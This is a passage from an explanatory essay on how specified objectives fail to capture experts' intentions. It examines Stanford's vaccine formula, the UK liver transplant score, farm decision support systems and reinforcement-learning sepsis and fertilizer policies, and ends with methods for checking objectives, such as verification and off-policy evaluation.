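If the emergency department is worth 0.70 points, recording it would raise the resident's score to 1.89, still just behind the radiologist's. Dropping only the extra points for people over 65 would lower the radiologist's score to 1.48, still ahead of a resident with no department recorded. With both changes, the resident would lead by 0.41. Different weights would change these margins, but age and the blank location would still both lower residents' scores.

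It made sense to give points for age, because Covid is far more dangerous to older people. Infections among colleagues are also some evidence of danger at work, but they include infections caught at home, and the formula didn't record whether an employee treated Covid patients in person. Adding a point for that would put the resident ahead, at 2.19, with no other change. Stanford could also have set a constraint that nobody who works from home gets a dose before the staff who treat Covid patients. Age could then decide the order within each group.

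The formula treated a blank location like a department with no infections, although residents worked in some of the most exposed departments. This is a different kind of fault, because even with a perfect list of features, the formula would have produced a wrong score from that blank.

Commentators disagreed about whether complexity was to blame. RTInsights' *Stanford’s Vaccine Mishap Blamed on Complex Algorithm* suggests that too many factors confused matters and that the team may not have tested them against real outcomes. Karen Hao, who reported on the formula for MIT Technology Review, told Marketplace that it was not that complex. The arithmetic was simple enough to do by hand, which supports her view. Before releasing the list, Stanford could have counted how many people in each job would get a dose, and would probably have noticed that only seven were residents.

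A resident who saw the formula beforehand would probably have asked what to enter under "department". But according to Angela Primbas, a resident quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*, the decision makers had consulted neither residents nor their department chairs. Palo Alto Online (2020) reports that Stanford Medicine took responsibility for what it called "errors in the execution" of its plan. Stanford Medicine dropped the formula and gave more of the first doses to front-line residents and fellows.

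### The UK's liver score

The UK has too few donated livers for everyone who needs one. Until 2018, each liver went first to a transplant centre in the donor's area, and the centre chose a patient mainly by need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge, then introduced a national ranking for most livers from brain-dead donors. The ranking uses the *Transplant Benefit Score*, which a program calculates from 7 facts about the donor and 21 about the patient.

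The body's Liver Advisory Group creates the allocation policy. Its specialists had reason to choose benefit, meaning the years of life gained, as the goal. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared ranking patients by need, by the expected result of the transplant, and by benefit. Ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gained the most years of life.

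The score measures benefit over five years:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers explained the score's five-year window by saying that data for this period were readily available and longer follow-up was not. They point out that about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the first part of the score, expected survival with a transplant, is close to 4.5 years for nearly everyone. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how long each patient would live without a transplant.

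Researchers applied the score to 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh, using synthetic data for some of the inputs. The medians were:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UK scale) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Predicted days alive without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

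The older patients scored almost twice as high, although their livers were no worse. Some of them could expect an offer even though their disease was too mild to meet the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients had to be extremely ill to expect one.

The effect of the horizon is easiest to see with lifetimes added. Suppose one patient from each group has the typical prediction, and that the younger one would live 35 years after a transplant and the older one 12. These two lifetimes are invented:

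| Years | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| With a transplant, whole life | 35 | 12 |
| With a transplant, first five years | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Without a transplant | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Gain over a whole life | 32.6 | 11.3 |
| Gain over five years | 1.9 | 3.7 |

The younger patient gains nearly three times as many years, but the score counts only about half as many because it excludes every year after the fifth.

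The horizon is only part of the explanation. The score also predicts that younger patients will live 598 days longer without a transplant than older patients with equally severe disease. If that is correct, older patients need transplants more urgently, and a ranking by urgency alone would also favour them. The researchers warned that the waiting-list data behind these predictions may be biased. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which rank patients by severity, favour neither age group.

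A patient group raised the problem with the horizon before the launch, telling the health service in 2015 that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It also asked for recognition of the effects of long waits on careers and families. So the group stated the concern explicitly in the consultation, but the designers left it out of the score. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the designers may not have realized how large the effect would be.

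The issue became widely known in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis. She had learned by accident that the score existed, and her liver doctors knew little about it. She saw how strongly the score depended on age when she used a public web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

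NHS Blood and Transplant replied that people under 40 did receive livers through the score. Over three financial years, it said, 133 patients aged 17 to 39 received a liver because they were judged to benefit from it more than anyone else in the country, and another 285 received livers by other routes. These figures disprove the claim that younger patients could not get a liver through the score, but judging whether they had a fair chance would require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were. TechInformed, citing the BBC, reports health service figures showing that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

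The scheme also had successes, as early deaths on the waiting list fell and death rates became more equal across ages. Later results are more mixed. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% after the change, compared with 10% to 11% before. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement came from sharing livers nationally, which began at the same time. If so, the service could have gained that part of the benefit with a different score.

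### Cancer patients and quality of life

The liver score had a second fault, which affected patients with liver cancer. Changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer", with everything else unchanged, raised the predicted survival without a transplant. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), a letter in The Lancet, drew attention to the problem and called for more transparency.

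The program used separate statistical models, one fitted to patients with cancer and the other to patients without it. Those with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look sensible on its own, and the absurdity appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both. Narayanan and colleagues compare this case with a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for people with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, but using it to withhold that care would have been disastrous.

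NHS Blood and Transplant updated the statistical estimates in October 2022. This did not settle how high cancer patients should rank, because many have better liver function than others on the list, and even an accurate five-year score may put them fairly low. In May 2023 the service also removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer. In September 2019, an untested software change had caused an error that altered which patients appeared in the ranking for eight days, but this was unrelated to what the experts had specified.

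Patients also objected that the score counts days alive regardless of what those days are like. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement from seven patient organizations, includes the account of a patient whose itching was so bad that they could hardly sleep, work or do basic tasks. A transplant that ends such suffering but adds few days of life within five years gets a low score. The organizations asked the service to include quality of life, but acknowledged that it is hard to compare across diseases. Including it could also create new unfairness, because adjusting years of life for their quality can lower the priority of disabled people, as Narayanan and colleagues note.

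A formal review of the scheme reported in 2025. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft, the review recommended that the score stop using age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a calculator for patients and doctors, an appeals process, and a simpler score based on need that would include quality of life. PSC Support was alarmed to read that some agreed changes had gone unimplemented for more than five years. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who had co-written the Lancet letter, and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation.

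A year later the same service changed a much simpler rule, which had ranked children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. Children had waited five times longer. After pressure from doctors and families, the service announced on 2 December 2026 that it would give children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week, according to *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026). The old rule made no predictions, so removing statistical predictions from an allocation system would not by itself protect the people it overlooks.

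### Which faults recurred?

In all three main cases, the designers replaced what they wanted with something easier to obtain:

| | Intended basis | Basis used |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | The best treatment this hospital can give this patient | A few specialists' choices, largely for invented cases |
| Stanford | Danger from Covid at work and if infected | Age and infections among colleagues |
| Liver score | Years of life gained | Days gained within five years |

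Government Technology describes the same failure in hospital software that used spending on a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients tended to cost less than equally sick white patients, so the software rated them as healthier.

Watson's customers, Stanford's residents, and liver patients and their doctors used the systems or depended on them, and they also played a large part in exposing the faults. Each group knew something that the specification lacked. These cases can't show how often expert panels go wrong, because no one writes such reports about systems that work well or fail unnoticed.

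Each of the other faults appeared in only one case. Watson depended on specialists from a single hospital. Stanford's formula counted a blank as a zero. The liver score's developers compared the results of two models they had fitted to different groups, and they went ahead despite a written warning about the time horizon. Better interviews would have helped with Watson and at Stanford, but the liver patients had already said what was wrong.

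The three systems also differed in how easily people could override their results. Doctors could ignore Watson's advice, and Stanford could revise its list within days, but Meredith found no way to override or appeal against her liver score. Transplant centres still kept control over livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its patients, because doctors could use them to help people whom the score had left waiting.

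## Why have farmers set aside systems built with agronomists?

A farmer who dislikes a program's advice can stop using the program, and many have. In the 1970s, agricultural researchers began to build *decision support systems*, programs that help a farmer compare possible actions. According to *Probing the enigma of the decision support system for farmers* (2002), these systems had seemed certain to become standard tools once farmers owned computers. By 2002, 75% of Australian grain growers owned computers and hundreds of affordable packages were on sale, but use of the systems had not grown with computer ownership. Ingram (2023), in *The cumulative tradition of decision support systems research*, likewise reports little evidence of uptake or sustained use.

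Decision support systems were a response to an earlier failure. *In Search of Effective Simulation-Based Intervention in Farm Management*, by McCown, Hochman and Carberry, describes about thirty years in which specialists used models to find the best action for a manager and managers ignored the results. Decision support was meant to leave the judgement to the manager, but McCown and his colleagues argue that in practice its developers went back to telling farmers what a rational manager ought to do.

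### Two cotton systems

SIRATAC, an Australian system, used insect counts from each field to recommend when to spray irrigated cotton. Larsen (1988), who wrote for the company that ran SIRATAC, reports in *SIRATAC Database uses and Siratac Ltd. Developments* that growers used it on 1,100 hectares in 1980 and 51,000 in 1987, with a sharp dip in 1986. Larsen also reports that about a quarter of the industry was using it and 35% had used it at some point, which means more than a quarter of those who had tried it had stopped. Macadem, Russell and colleagues (1989), in *SIRATAC*, set out to investigate its perceived "poor adoption rate".

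The company went into liquidation in the middle of that year. *Economic Optimisation in SIRATAC* (1990) attributes this partly to on-line management systems having become a technical dead end by 1988. Researchers abandoned a rewritten version in early 1990. But a group of users kept the old program running for two more seasons, so some growers still valued it.

The American system paired GOSSYM, which simulated a cotton plant from emergence to maturity using the weather, soil, planting density and nitrogen supply, with COMAX, which searched for the practices that would give the best growth and yield. About 150 farmers used the pair in 1988, according to Lambert (1989), in *Crop Simulation for the Analysis and Management of Cotton Production Systems*. Boone, Reddy and colleagues report that GOSSYM had more than 600 registered users by 1994, including researchers and public advisers. ICAC,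 an intergovernmental committee on cotton, reported in 1996 that two independent surveys had found that farmers who used the system earned extra income.

Even so, *Farming systems models* (Carberry, Bange and colleagues, about 2002) lists both systems among those that disappeared despite heavy public investment and promotion. Parts of SIRATAC survived in CottonLOGIC, a free program that one in five Australian cotton growers and consultants actively used.

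### What the programs did not count

COMAX aimed at growth and yield, so others had to add the costs of labour and machinery. Watkins, Lu and Reddy (1998), in *An economic evaluation of alternative pix application strategies for cotton production*, did this for a chemical that keeps cotton plants compact. They simulated 12 spraying plans in Mississippi and took the costs of fuel, repairs, labour, chemicals and interest from farm budgets. Including these costs changed the best plan on sandy loam but not on clay loam. On sandy loam, the plan with the highest expected yield had four sprayings, while the most profitable had one, at a medium dose. On clay loam, the same four-spray plan was the most profitable and tied for the highest expected yield.

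The programs also took up farmers' time, which yield forecasts did not account for. Growers complained that entering data into SIRATAC was slow and complicated, and the company responded with a hand-held terminal for use in the field. GOSSYM's users also complained about the data and time it required, the cost of equipment, and the lack of technical support.

Risk was another difficulty. SIRATAC had an option to tolerate more insects early in the season if the crop was ahead of schedule and the program predicted no yield loss. It usually saved one or two sprays, but most growers left it off because the industry still disagreed about early protection, according to *SIRATAC PEST MANAGEMENT TRIALS* (1988). A grower who skipped a spray saved a little money but bore the whole loss if the prediction was wrong. The growers may also have had good agronomic reasons for caution. By 1990 researchers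 increasingly doubted that cotton could recover from early insect damage as well as they had assumed, which made SIRATAC's crop model less useful for optimization.

McCown and colleagues put more weight on farmers' wish to stay in charge. They quote Arie de Geus, a former Shell manager, who said he had never met a decision maker willing to accept someone else's model when it was meant to make him act and he would answer for the result. De Geus described the attitude as "I'll make up my own mind". Adding terms to a yield formula would not resolve that objection, because it concerns who makes the decision.

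Their other explanation is that most farmers are doing well enough most of the time. A farmer may have an insect problem one month and a staff problem the next, so a program that covers only one of them is seldom worth learning. All these explanations are plausible, but nobody seems to have counted how many farmers stopped using the systems for each reason.

### Did farmers learn the rules and move on?

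Falling use could also be a sign of success, because a grower who has followed a program for several seasons may know what it will recommend and no longer need to run it. Larsen wrote that SIRATAC's principles were "well entrenched" in the industry, even among growers who did not use the program. Surveys of CottonLOGIC's users found that learning was one of its main benefits.

The best evidence for this reading comes from FARMSCAPE, an Australian project in which scientists ran a crop simulator for farmers and discussed the results with them. The farmers learned to think of soil as a leaky bucket, whose size and current contents determine how long a crop can go without rain. Some bought ovens and balances to measure soil moisture. After the project ended and they lost the simulator, several worked out their own shortcuts. Ten years later, one farmer described watching his neighbours prepare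 to plant with 30 cm of moist soil while he waited for at least 60 to 70 cm before sowing sorghum, and more for cotton.

This shows that a farmer can keep a rule after losing the program they learned it from, but it is one interview, reported by the scientists who ran the project. Learning also can't explain why 65% of the Australian cotton industry had never used SIRATAC, unless those growers picked up its rules from neighbours and consultants. A better test would be to compare spraying by former users with spraying by growers who had never used it. Remembered rules can also go out of date. SIRATAC's staff recalculated every season how well each chemical worked, and growers who had left would not have received the new figures.

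### What farmers thought of learned fertilizer plans

Reinforcement learning has revived the attempt to plan for farmers, and Wang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Integrating Trust Modeling into Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, asked farmers about the results. They trained policies to fertilize simulated corn in Iowa, using the weather of 1999, a year without extremes. In dollars and kilograms per hectare, the full reward was

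reward = 0.22 × yield − 1.5 × nitrogen − 15 × leached nitrate − 3 × passes

Each pass therefore offset the value of about 14 kg of corn (3/0.22). The researchers trained one policy on the full formula and three others on versions that dropped the charge for leaching, the charge for passes, or both. They also included an expert's plan that came with the simulator.

Of the 71 farmers who took part, 54 gave usable answers. They first ranked the five plans from 1 (least preferred) to 5 and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5, knowing only the dates and amounts of fertilizer. Then they learned where each plan came from and what it would achieve, and answered again.

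| Plan | Passes | Nitrogen (lb/acre) | Leaching (expert = 100%) | Net income ($/acre) | Preference, before → after | Trust, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 200 | 100% | 684 | 3.13 → 2.91 | 3.42 → 3.67 |
| AI, full reward | 3 | 151 | 38% | 708 | 3.09 → 2.83 | 3.30 → 3.58 |
| AI, leaching free | 4 | 156 | 54% | 707 | 3.21 → 3.70 | 3.21 → 3.39 |
| AI, passes free | 8 | 160 | 35% | 693 | 3.11 → 2.60 | 3.04 → 3.13 |
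| AI, both free | 6 | 147 | 62% | 700 | 2.47 → 2.96 | 3.52 → 3.39 |

Yields differed by less than 1%. The farmers objected mainly to the timing and number of passes. Some said they trusted a plan more if it called for spreading fertilizer in April or May, as they did, and about three-quarters thought two or three passes were right. Some were also suspicious of efforts to reduce leaching because they expected to lose income.

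Many participants said that net income had changed their minds, but their rankings fit that explanation poorly. The plan trained on the full reward earned a dollar more than the favourite and needed one fewer pass, yet it came fourth out of five. Wang and colleagues suspect that its lower leaching counted against it, or its dates may have suited farmers less. As with Slovic's stockbrokers, the reasons people gave did not fully explain their choices. The farmers also trusted the expert's plan most but did not prefer it. With only 54 people, several of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

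### Adding trust to the reward

Wang and colleagues then turned the survey into a formula, based on a theory that trust depends on a person's ability, benevolence and integrity:

trust = ability × benevolence × integrity

Ability is itself a product of four parts:

ability = (Y / 8,649) × 1 / cosh(0.1 × (N − 196)) × 0.5 / |F − 2.5| × (O + 1) / (F + 1)

Y is the yield, compared with the American average in 1999. N is the total nitrogen, compared with 196 kg per hectare, the middle of the range farmers reported using. Cosh equals 1 at zero and rises steeply on both sides, so a plan 20 kg above or below 196 loses almost three-quarters of its score. F is the number of passes, with two or three scoring best, and O is the number of passes in April and May.

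Benevolence depends on L, the nitrate leached in kilograms per hectare:

benevolence = exp(−((L − 0.14) / 0.1)²)

A plan that leached nothing would score only 0.14 out of 1, a figure that comes from the plan farmers liked best. The score is low because the researchers took very low leaching as a sign that the program prioritized the environment over the farmer. They set integrity at 1, assuming that a reputable, independent team had built the program and explained it openly.

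The program treated this score and the farming reward as separate goals, found a set of plans with different trade-offs between them, and chose one by weighting the two goals equally. The researchers left the charge for passes out of the reward to isolate the effect of trust.

| | With trust | Without trust | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (kg/ha) | 9,245 | 9,248 | 9,248 |
| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | 190 | 180 | 224 |
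| Leached nitrate (kg/ha) | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Passes | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Reward | 1,747 | 1,763 | 1,697 |
| Trust score | 0.87 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |

Adding trust removed six passes and reduced yield almost not at all. The reward fell by about 1%, but only because it didn't include a charge for passes. With the survey's labour cost of $3 an acre per pass, the trust-aware plan would earn about $702 an acre, compared with $693 for the plan without trust. However, the earlier plan trained on the full reward earned $708 with three passes, so a simple charge for each pass had already solved most of the problem without a model of trust.

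### Better or only more familiar?

A familiar plan may be a better one, because farmers' usual dates and number of passes reflect limits on labour, machinery and field access that the simulator doesn't contain. Staying close to them can keep a plan within those limits, as staying close to ordinary practice did in the insulin simulations. But the same formula preserves the usual amount of nitrogen, which may be partly habit or insurance.

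Wang and colleagues' tests in other weather show that including trust can lower a plan's reward. With temperatures 5°C higher, yields fell by almost half whatever the plan. The program without trust cut nitrogen to 60 kg and had a reward of 981, while the trust-aware one still spread 190 kg for practically the same yield and had a reward of 792. With 80% less rain, the program without trust used 100 kg and the trust-aware one used 190 kg, again with a lower reward. Dry weather also reduced leaching to almost nothing, which the formula counted as a lack of benevolence. The farmers had answered for a normal year and had not been asked what they would do in a drought.

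There is also little evidence that the score measures trust. It ranks the four AI plans roughly as the farmers did, but the researchers built it from those same farmers' answers. It gives the expert's plan 0.01, although the farmers trusted that plan most. Wang and colleagues attribute that trust to the farmers' general confidence in human experts. If they are right, trust depends partly on who proposes a plan, and changing the fertilizer dates can't affect that part. No farmer rated the trust-aware plan, so its score of 0.87 is an untested prediction.

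### Knowing crops and knowing a farm

An agronomist knows how wheat responds to nitrogen on many farms. The farmer knows what else has to happen on this one. Their answers about the invented wheat field might differ like this:

| Subject | Agronomist | Farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Second pass | "The crop needs it in April." | "The contractor plants potatoes in April." |
| Total nitrogen | "About 190 kg on this soil." | "I can't pay for the last load until I've sold the calves." |
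| Wet ground | "Wheels damage this soil when it's wet." | "The gateway floods first, so I can't even get in." |

Many agronomists learn some of the second kind of knowledge from their clients, as the agronomist in the wheat example learned about the contractor. But limits on cash and labour usually apply to the whole farm. A fifth pass may gain 60 kg on the wheat but lose far more on the potatoes if it takes the tractor away at the wrong time, and an optimizer that plans only the wheat leaves out that loss.

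How much risk is acceptable also depends on the farm. Suppose plan G scores 9,400 in four seasons out of five and 7,000 in the fifth, while plan H always scores 8,800. An optimizer that maximizes expected reward chooses G because its average is higher, at 8,920. A farmer who needs 8,000 every year to repay a loan would choose H. The engineer could add a constraint that allows at most a 5% chance of a season below 8,000, but an agronomist might not know about the loan.

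Recent research has begun to treat differences between farms as part of the problem. In *AGRIMANAGER*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to manage crops in three simulators. The instructions to the model list what the farm can measure, which actions are possible and what the goal is, so the same model can run on a farm with fewer sensors or no irrigation, whereas an ordinary neural network can't run if its inputs change. Training on one simulator mostly made the model worse on the others, though training on a mixture worked better. The researchers tested the models only in simulation and compared them with a fixed set of rules that they had not calibrated against experts. The approach also handles only differences that somebody writes into the instructions, so the calves and the gateway would still be missing.

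In FARMSCAPE, by contrast, farmers proposed the actions, which already respected their limits, and the simulator predicted how the crop would respond on their soil. Jamie Grant, who farms near Dalby in Queensland, thought he had missed his chance to plant corn because the ground had stayed wet until mid-October. The simulator predicted that yields would keep rising with later planting until the end of the month, so he planted and averaged more than 7.5 tonnes a hectare. One good season doesn't prove the prediction right, but Grant had made the decision himself. The method needs a trained person to run the simulator, and by 2002 the project had prepared four consulting companies to offer this service for a fee.

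## How can one check that an objective captures what the experts meant?

Jamie Grant found out how good his decision was when he harvested the corn. Engineers who turn experts' limits into an objective need to find its faults sooner, before anyone uses the optimizer's plans on a field or a patient. They can learn very little about those faults from the score. Plan B's score of 8,820, for example, was evidence only that the search had worked.

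Comparing scores from two formulas doesn't help either. When the formula subtracts 45 kg per pass, plan A scores 8,460, less than plan B scored under the original formula, yet the farmer prefers plan A. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* makes the same point about sepsis policies trained on different rewards and warns of "reward circularity", judging a policy by the objective that produced it. Useful checks draw on evidence from outside the formula. The ones below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

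### Known cases and extreme plans

The quickest check is to score plans that the experts have already judged. The agronomist might compare plan A with a copy that delays the last dose until after flowering. If the simulator predicts the same yield for both, both score 8,460, so her preference for plan A shows that the formula lacks a feature for timing. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient summarizes many such comparisons in one number. Engineers can repeat the test after every change to the objective, but it finds only faults that someone thought to test for.

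As in a critique loop, the optimizer can supply cases that nobody thought of. Engineers show the experts its highest-scoring plans and those furthest from ordinary practice. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found a serious fault by checking their sepsis policies on the sickest patients, for whom the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records contained no equally ill patients who had gone untreated, so the program rated minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely or never tried on such patients, above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results.

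In another experiment, their program controlled only when to put a patient on a breathing tube, and it did so noticeably more often than clinicians. It had learned which patients needed more care, but the breathing tube was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

A clinician could spot either fault quickly if she saw the right patients, but she is less likely to notice a dose that is slightly wrong for thousands of ordinary patients.

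### Formal verification

In *formal verification*, engineers state a property precisely, and a program either proves that the policy always has it or finds a case where it doesn't. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor for each group. A program could therefore check all 750 recommendations and list those that withhold treatment from a group with low blood pressure. This check could still miss patients whose pressure is too low if their group's average is normal.

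Properties that unfold over time also require a model of how the situation changes. Suppose each of four fertilizer passes has a 5% chance of heavy rain the next day, independently of the others. The chance that rain washes away at least one dose is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

so a program can prove that the plan breaks a limit of 10%. The proof is only as good as the figure of 5%.

A sepsis model with 750 groups and 25 treatments needs far more figures, because it has 750 × 25 × 750, or about 14 million, probabilities of moving from one group to another. The records that Gottesman and colleagues used cover 19,275 patients with about 13 treatment steps each, or about 250,000 in all, so at least 98% of the possible moves would never appear. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, complain that the system's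 developers gave no evidence that their model fitted the data.

Verification is the most thorough check for a stated limit, but engineers have to write the property first, so it can't find limits that nobody has mentioned.

### Estimates from past records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates from past records how well an untried policy would have done. The usual method is *importance sampling*, which gives each recorded patient a weight. At every decision, one divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that doctors would choose it, and the patient's weight is the product of these ratios. The estimate is then

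sum of (weight × outcome) / number of patients

In this invented example, each of 100 patients needed one decision:

| Patients | Number | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, untreated | 40 | 38 |
| Mild, treated | 10 | 10 |
| Severe, untreated | 5 | 1 |
| Severe, treated | 45 | 27 |

Suppose the new policy never treats anyone. Treated patients get a weight of zero. Doctors left 80% of mild cases untreated, so those patients get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. They left only 10% of severe cases untreated, so those get 1/0.1 = 10. Estimated survival is

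(38 × 1.25 + 1 × 10) / 100 = 57.5%

76% of patients survived under the doctors, so the estimate correctly makes the policy look bad. But the estimate depends heavily on the one untreated survivor among the severe cases, and would have been 47.5% if that patient had died.

Now suppose the records don't show severity. Doctors left 45% of all patients untreated, so each of the 39 untreated survivors gets a weight of 1/0.45 = 2.22, and the estimate rises to 86.7%. Never treating anyone now looks better than the doctors' care, because most untreated patients had mild cases. Severity affected both the treatment and the outcome, which statisticians call *confounding*.

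Gottesman and colleagues found both problems in real patient records. Their test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended. The rest had a weight of zero. Those 25 had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias. With one version, a policy of never treating anyone seemed to outperform every other policy.

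Some researchers use a simpler check, plotting mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received. Mortality was lowest where the two matched, which seemed to favour the learned policy. But Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Because sicker patients receive larger doses, a policy that mostly recommends small ones will look good on this check, as Fang and colleagues' policy did. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* relates patients' outcomes to how far their doctors departed from each policy. This comparison could mislead in the same way unless the analysis adjusts fully for severity.

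### Doubts about the AI Clinician

Jeter and colleagues noticed that in the AI Clinician's published results, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of 500 repetitions. They rebuilt the system using 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. The rebuilt system recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of low blood pressure.

They blame this partly on the evaluation. If the system chooses a different treatment from the doctors in a difficult case, importance sampling gives that case almost no weight. If the patient then dies, the death barely lowers the system's score but counts fully against the doctors. They also blame the reward, which gave no points for restoring blood pressure, a goal most clinicians would consider too obvious to mention.

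Jeter and colleagues used different patients and one-hour rather than four-hour steps, so the original system might have treated that patient differently. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied with further details of their work in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the system's developers, had also co-written the paper by Gottesman and colleagues, so they knew the weaknesses of such estimates.

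A simulator allows a more direct test because researchers can run the policy and see what happens. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag, who hid simulated sepsis patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning program. Estimates from the records overrated the resulting policy, which did poorly when the researchers ran it in the simulator.

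*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a confounder that is harder to remove. Guidelines call for more vasopressor as shock worsens, but doctors often stop the drug when they move a dying patient to comfort care, and the records don't label this decision. A program may therefore learn to withdraw the drug from patients who are getting worse, and the standard measure of how closely its doses match the doctors' doesn't reveal the fault. The paper proposes counterfactual audits, which test what the program would do if the facts were different. For example, an engineer could change a patient's record to show worse blood pressure and check that the recommended dose doesn't fall.

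Researchers use importance sampling despite these problems. *EHR-MPC* (2026) warns that the estimates vary widely when a policy differs from doctors' practice, but includes them for comparison with earlier sepsis research. It also tests policies on simulated patients, and those results depend on the simulation's accuracy.

### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to the narrower question of when to give vasopressin to patients in septic shock. Doctors disagree about when to add it to norepinephrine, the drug these patients usually receive first to raise their blood pressure. The study used records of 14,453 patients from 232 American hospitals. The researchers trained a program on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from elsewhere.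 Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the program decided only whether to start vasopressin.

The reward had five parts: mortality, lactate (which rises when tissues lack oxygen), blood pressure, a score for organ failure, and the norepinephrine dose. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a site that appraises intensive care research, lists the points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
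| Lactate falls within six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure returns to at least 65 within four hours | +1 |
| Organ failure score falls within six hours | +3 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls within four hours | +1 |

The program recommended vasopressin for 87% of the patients in the outside hospitals, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with the doctors' 0.37). The expected reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was higher for the program's recommendations than for the doctors' decisions.

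The researchers also compared deaths directly. After they adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctors' decisions matched the program's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This result is more persuasive than the estimated reward because it doesn't depend on the points for short-term improvements. But the records didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors had brought it under control. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were linked to both survival and agreement with the program by a ratio of about 1.46.

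The norepinephrine part of the reward may be flawed. Vasopressin tends to reduce the need for norepinephrine, as Kalimouttou and colleagues note from earlier trials, so starting it can earn a point even if the patient is no better off. The organ failure score may reward the same change again. In the standard version, the circulation score falls from 4 to 3 when the norepinephrine dose drops below 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. If vasopressin lets a doctor cut the dose from 0.12 to 0.08, the program could earn 4 reward points, a fifth of the penalty for a death, with no other change in the patient.

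The published results don't settle whether these points drove the advice. The estimated gain was largest for the norepinephrine part, at 35, but the gain for mortality was 29, and the margins of error overlap. This breakdown can't show what the program would have advised without the norepinephrine part. Retraining the program without that part would test this directly, but the paper doesn't list such a test among its additional analyses.

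Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal weights, and the results were no longer statistically significant. According to The Bottom Line, the change applied to the parts other than mortality. Norepinephrine's share of the points for short-term improvement would then have risen from one in six to one in four, so this analysis can't isolate its effect. But it shows that the apparent advantage depends on weights that, according to the review, seem arbitrary. For example, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours earns the same 24 points for survival as one who dies after 44 hours (44 − 20). The results also lost significance when the researchers used two-hour steps.

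In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah sees the study as support for starting vasopressin earlier, but not as evidence that the program decides better than clinicians. Earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, so even the case for starting it earlier needs caution.

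### Blinded comparisons

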